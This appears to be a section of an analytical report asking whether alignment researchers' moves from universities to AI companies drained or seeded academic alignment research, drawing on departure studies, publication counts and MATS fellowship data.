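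If an advisor stops sharing ideas, the quality of students' work should suffer most among those whose topics are closest to the advisor's. The effect should appear slowly. If the timing matches that in *Superstar Extinction*, it would become visible around 2025 or 2026 for Bowman's students and a year later for Mądry's. Students who still write papers with their advisor should lose less.

Students who start a doctorate after an advisor has left are likely to be worse off than those who were already in the group. If the four-to-six-year delay in Gofman and Jin's results applies here, the 2023 departures would most affect students graduating between 2027 and 2029.

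Fewer students will probably become professors if their department has lost much of its strength in their subject. Waldinger's estimate implies that if faculty quality fell by one standard deviation, which is a very large drop, a group of eight students would produce 0.8 fewer professors. Even an effect that large would be impossible to detect in a single group.

None of these studies predicts how many students will follow an advisor to a company. The dismissed mathematicians and the life scientists who died could not recruit their students, and Kikuchi and Nakajima measured only publications. Gofman and Jin's test would detect only a very large movement of students.

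For the field as a whole, the life-science results predict fewer papers from the departed advisors' academic collaborators and more from newcomers, many from other subjects. The newcomers should bring different methods and produce a disproportionate share of the influential work. They should arrive more slowly where the remaining professors control most of the grants and student places, or where outsiders still see the departed advisor as their strongest competitor.

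## Whether the departures drained or seeded academic alignment research

Research on dismissed and deceased professors suggests that losing a professor can damage a group but also make room for newcomers. Some people worry that moves to AI companies are draining universities, while others expect the departures to seed new academic work.

The departures drained academic alignment research if they left fewer places to do a PhD on alignment, fewer open publications, and no successors for the professors who left. They seeded it if former students became professors, the groups survived, and students who gained access to a company's models brought what they learned back to a university. Both can happen at once. When Sam Bowman went to Anthropic, NYU lost an advisor who took new students, and two years later his postdoc Shi Feng opened a lab at George Washington University. Whether this is a net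 loss depends on how many students each professor would have trained.

### Fewer places for new students

Bowman is the only one of the five advisors at frontier companies who has publicly stopped recruiting students, though it is unknown whether Aleksander Mądry or Anca Dragan has admitted anyone since 2023. Four cohorts of new students have started at NYU since Bowman left, in the autumns of 2023 to 2026. If he would otherwise have taken one student a year, David Duvenaud's usual rate, his absence has removed four places.

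Students who have not yet chosen an advisor can also lose out. TuttoTech's *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026), which summarises *The Atlantic*'s reporting, lists cancelled courses and fewer chances to work with leading researchers among the harms. Tracking only the departed professor's students would miss these harms.

Professors and department chairs at four American universities gave Fortune conflicting views. Some feared that company offers were depleting the departments that train the next generation of PhD students, while others saw academia as a thriving part of a booming job market. Both could be right, since high pay for graduates may attract applicants to doctoral programmes while drawing away the people who would supervise them.

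A department may find it harder to replace a professor who takes leave than one who resigns, because the professor on leave still holds the post and the department may be unable to offer anyone else a permanent job. Bowman, Mądry and Dragan all appear to have kept their posts. Colleagues can take over the existing students, as He He seems to have done for Jacob Pfau, but each one may fill a place that would have gone to an applicant.

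The damage also depends on who else is in the department. Berkeley still has Stuart Russell, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI's undated staff page lists five postdocs working with him. That is a substantial group, but much of the center's alignment work depends on one professor.

### Whether professors on leave will return

Joey Gonzalez, a Berkeley computer scientist who was one of Lisa Dunlap's advisors, expects most of his colleagues now on leave at AI companies to stay there. In comments to The Information, relayed by 张, he explained that leave is supposed to help a university because professors learn things in industry that nobody outside can, then return to teach them to students. But he argued that someone with access to a company's resources would find it very hard to go back to doing research with poorly equipped graduate students.

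The gap in equipment between universities and companies has grown. Academic labs working alone developed about 65% of large machine-learning models in the early 2010s but less than 10% in the 2020s, according to 爱范儿. Pieter Abbeel, one of Dylan Hadfield-Menell's advisors, worked at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017 and was still a Berkeley professor afterwards. His return is weak evidence against Gonzalez, because going back to a university then meant giving up much less than it does now.

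The alignment advisors' record mostly fits his prediction so far. Four of the five took leave, and only Duvenaud has returned. The other three have been away for between nearly three years and a little over four. Mądry is the strongest example because he left OpenAI and then rejoined it, apparently without returning to MIT in between. But four people is a very small sample, and none of the three still away has announced a resignation.

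Control over research questions matters as well as equipment. Duvenaud valued the freedom that tenure gave him to choose his own, whereas a company can change a researcher's subject at any time. 爱范儿, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that over the past year Google has reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the original paper on AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures. Nearly a quarter of the full-time core authors have left Google. A Google research head replied that the science team had widened its work without changing direction. Even so, a professor who joined a company to study one subject might find a modest university lab more attractive after a reorganisation like this.

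If computing power is the main obstacle, governments could help. *Attention and Money Is All You Need* suggests that providing public computing and access to data may matter as much as traditional research subsidies. Such support would help both professors who stayed and those deciding whether to return.

The professors who left can reasonably argue that they did not abandon alignment research. Dragan wanted to contribute to alignment in industry as well, and Grosse's influence study depended on access to Anthropic's models. These points support the view that alignment research as a whole gained from the moves, but a university can still lose a supervisor.

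The strength of this reply also depends on how many people a company already has working on alignment. Duvenaud thought Anthropic had plenty of capable people doing so by the time he left. If so, one more professor adds less there than in 2022 or 2023, while a department with only two or three people in the field still loses just as much when one leaves.

Who employs the experts may also matter. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026) warns that as professors and students leave for AI companies, society risks losing the expertise to govern what those companies build. A researcher at Anthropic may know more about its models than anyone at a university, but can't be an independent judge of them.

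### Research behind company walls

The same economists found that researchers who move to industry publish far fewer papers, but the loss may be smaller in alignment than in other fields. TuttoTech reports that the research companies still publish tends to be about safety rather than the abilities of their most advanced models. The public record of the five advisors is consistent with this, since Bowman, Grosse, Duvenaud, Mądry and Dragan all published after joining a company.

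In *Billionaire Databricks and Perplexity Co-Founder Pitches AI Researchers*, Bratton describes frontier companies publishing less of their AI research as they race to build the best models. Andy Konwinski, the co-founder in the title, wants academics to respond by publishing more of their work openly.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) counted papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. They found 795 from six American universities, including NYU, MIT and Berkeley, and 383 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the universities accounted for about two-thirds of the total. They included a paper if at least one author worked at one of these institutions, and they used OpenAI's o3-mini model to help decide which papers were about safety and reliability.

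The category includes topics outside alignment, such as bias, which only the academic researchers were still studying. The companies concentrated on alignment and testing models before release. The universities' share of alignment papers alone could therefore be well below two-thirds. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each had far more citations for their safety work than any of the six universities.

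This count can't show whether the departures reduced academic research. It adds up more than five years of papers, so a recent fall at one university would barely change the total. It also leaves out Toronto. For much of their analysis, Strauss and colleagues divided each paper among its authors' institutions and gave every author a single affiliation, with priority to the companies and universities in the study. Grosse's share of a paper would therefore go to Anthropic if he listed both employers, even if he had written it with a Toronto student about the student's thesis.

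Access to a company may also seed less open research than its defenders hope. Strauss and colleagues write that academic partnerships with AI companies usually come with tight restrictions, including company approval before publication. A student who returns to a university after such a project may have learned things that the paper leaves out and be unable to use all of them.

### Former students who became professors

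Hadfield-Menell runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group at MIT, whose subjects include value learning (working out what people want from what they do), incentives, recommendation systems and policy. Dragan was one of his advisors at Berkeley, so the group is an example of what her professorship, rather than her departure, contributed to academic alignment research. He finished his doctorate years before she joined Google DeepMind, and the group dates from 2021.

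The same is true of the other people from Dragan's lab who are known to have become professors, including Dorsa Sadigh and Andreea Bobu. All of them had left the lab by the end of 2023. If anything, their careers support the argument that the departures drained academic research, because they show what universities may lose if Dragan now trains fewer people.

Only Feng and Andrew Ilyas are known to have become professors after training partly under an absent advisor, and both had done much of their training before the advisor left.

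It is too early to expect anyone else to have become a professor. A student who started a PhD in autumn 2022 and took the median 5.7 years would finish in 2028, and many would then do a postdoc before applying for faculty jobs. Advisors who stayed in academia also train people who become professors. Karthika Mohan, a postdoc with Russell until 2021, is now an assistant professor at Oregon State University, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI. So a new professor from a departed advisor's group would not by itself show that the departure helped.

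New groups also take a long time to replace lost doctoral places. If a professor takes one student a year and each stays 5.7 years, the group needs five or six years to reach full size. If Feng recruits at that rate, the lab he opened in 2024 will be full around 2030.

Company money has done little to speed this up. Microsoft's gift to Bowman's old group was small, and Feng's largest known grant came from a philanthropic funder. There is no sign that Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind compensated a university for the supervisor it lost.

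### Mentoring from inside the companies

Departed advisors can still train newcomers through MATS, a nonprofit fellowship that pairs people entering AI safety with experienced researchers. Bowman and Grosse are both mentors. Bowman leads a group on AI alignment and welfare at Anthropic, according to his MATS profile. In its call for summer 2026, MATS offered fellows a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing and a research manager for 12 weeks. According to MATS, the autumn programme began on 28 September, lasts ten weeks and is part of a move to three cohorts a year.

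A PhD takes a median of 5.7 years, about 25 times as long as a twelve-week fellowship. According to his mentoring page, Grosse offers each fellow one or two hours a week alone with him, or 12 to 24 hours over a summer. A doctoral student who met an advisor for one hour a week, 45 weeks a year, would get about 256 hours by graduation. During the fellowship, though, a fellow may get more attention from Grosse each week than some doctoral students get from a busy professor.

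Grosse also asks for fellows who have already learned much of what a doctorate teaches. They should know numerical linear algebra, have worked with the internals of language models, and be able to read the literature, run experiments and interpret the results independently for weeks at a time. He has projects ready for them and gives the strongest more freedom. The arrangement is a better fit for a doctoral student who wants access to his ideas for a summer than for a recent graduate who still needs to learn how to do research.

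About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in the MATS fellowship in summer 2026, according to an analysis of its admissions and alumni. At three cohorts of that size a year, MATS would train about 360 people annually, far more than any university alignment group could take. But the fellows would not receive a degree or keep the same supervisor for long.

In an earlier call for applicants, MATS reported that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. More than 200 were at a group of employers that included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, but also the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation RAND and several nonprofits. MATS gave only one figure for the whole group, so it is unclear whether the programme mainly supplies companies.

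The results of a MATS alumni survey from the third quarter of 2025 imply that about 81% of 106 respondents were at a "frontier lab" and about 95% at an AI safety organisation. The two groups must overlap heavily, and the published analysis defines neither, so the survey doesn't clearly show how many alumni joined frontier labs. Successful alumni were also more likely to answer. The survey is more useful on how MATS helps people get jobs, with 24 respondents crediting professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. A mentor at Anthropic can therefore help a fellow get hired, much as an advisor can help a student.

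*MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024), an older survey with a clearer response rate, reports answers from 72 people, or 46% of the alumni of the first four programmes. Of those 72, 78% (about 56) were working on alignment. Those programmes had roughly 157 alumni, so the true share would be 36% if none of the people who didn't answer worked on alignment, and 90% if all of them did.

Individual answers to that survey show that MATS can lead people into academic alignment research or away from it. One person had gone back to a PhD at Imperial College London and was trying to turn an idea from the fellowship into a doctoral project. Another was a postdoc working on unrelated topics who thought about alignment in their spare time. Three alumni of the full programme said they were working on AI capabilities. Two of them were at Anthropic, including one whose job combined alignment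 with training new models.

Figures for one small group are more encouraging for universities. MATS reported that in a cohort of 36 who had finished its main programme and stayed on for further research in spring 2024, 22% were pursuing a PhD that December and 6% worked at technical safety organisations. If these figures cover the whole cohort, about eight people were doctoral students, though some may have enrolled before they joined MATS. Mentoring of this kind can prepare people for a PhD or add to one, but the students still need university supervisors, so it increases the demand for academic advisors without increasing the supply.

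### What growth in the field can show

AI faculties have grown despite the departures. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025) estimates that the number of AI professors nearly doubled over a decade. It uses CSRankings, a database of computer science departments, and splits each professor evenly among the areas they publish in, so someone active in four areas counts as a quarter of a professor in each. Papers per AI professor also doubled, to more than 4.5 a year. A department that lost half its AI professors over that decade could therefore still publish as much as before, so its paper count is a poor guide to how many students it can supervise.

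These figures cover all of AI, and nobody appears to have published a count of professors who take alignment students. The nearest substitutes are estimates of how many people work on AI safety. Respondents to a question that Vaipan posted on the Effective Altruism Forum gave figures of about 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, of whom about 600 do technical work. One respondent suspected that academic safety research had grown faster than the new organisations outside universities.

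The 2025 estimate is based on one person's search for relevant organisations, visits to their websites and judgement of how many people at each worked on safety. University groups account for roughly a fifth of the technical total. The list shows Bowman's NYU group closing in 2024 with five people, and Feng's lab opening the same year and having three people by 2025. On those figures, Feng's lab has replaced a little over half of what NYU lost, not counting anyone who moved to He He's group.

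But the list is too rough to settle the question. It has no entries for Grosse, Duvenaud or Mądry, so growth or decline in their groups would not affect the total. It still places David Krueger at Cambridge, which he left in 2024. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that the center had about 18 technical researchers, not the ten listed, and that many academics who work on safety don't belong to an organisation with that label. The list also misses recent departures. Dawn Song, a Berkeley computer security professor who has her own entry, joined Meta in June 2026, according to a headline on the same site as 张's article.

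Even accurate totals would not show what the departures caused. The release of ChatGPT increased both students' interest in alignment and the companies' demand for professors, so the field could have grown at the same time as the departures and would perhaps have grown faster without them. A fairer test would compare departments that lost an advisor with similar ones that didn't. Suppose that the first group admitted three alignment students a year before the departures and four afterwards, while the second went from three to seven. The effect of the departures would be

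(4 − 3) − (7 − 3) = −3

students a year, even though both groups had grown. If some applicants who would have gone to the first group went to the second instead, this would overstate the loss to the field as a whole.

Counting the students who left for companies can overstate how many future academics universities lost. Only 20% of new AI doctorates took academic jobs in 2022, so if all eight students in a group went to companies after their advisor left, the expected loss would be 1.6 academics. The larger loss may be the research that students do before they graduate, most of which they can publish. If nobody else took the four students Bowman might have admitted, academic alignment research would lose about 23 years of doctoral work (4 students × 5.7 years), but on average less than one future academic.
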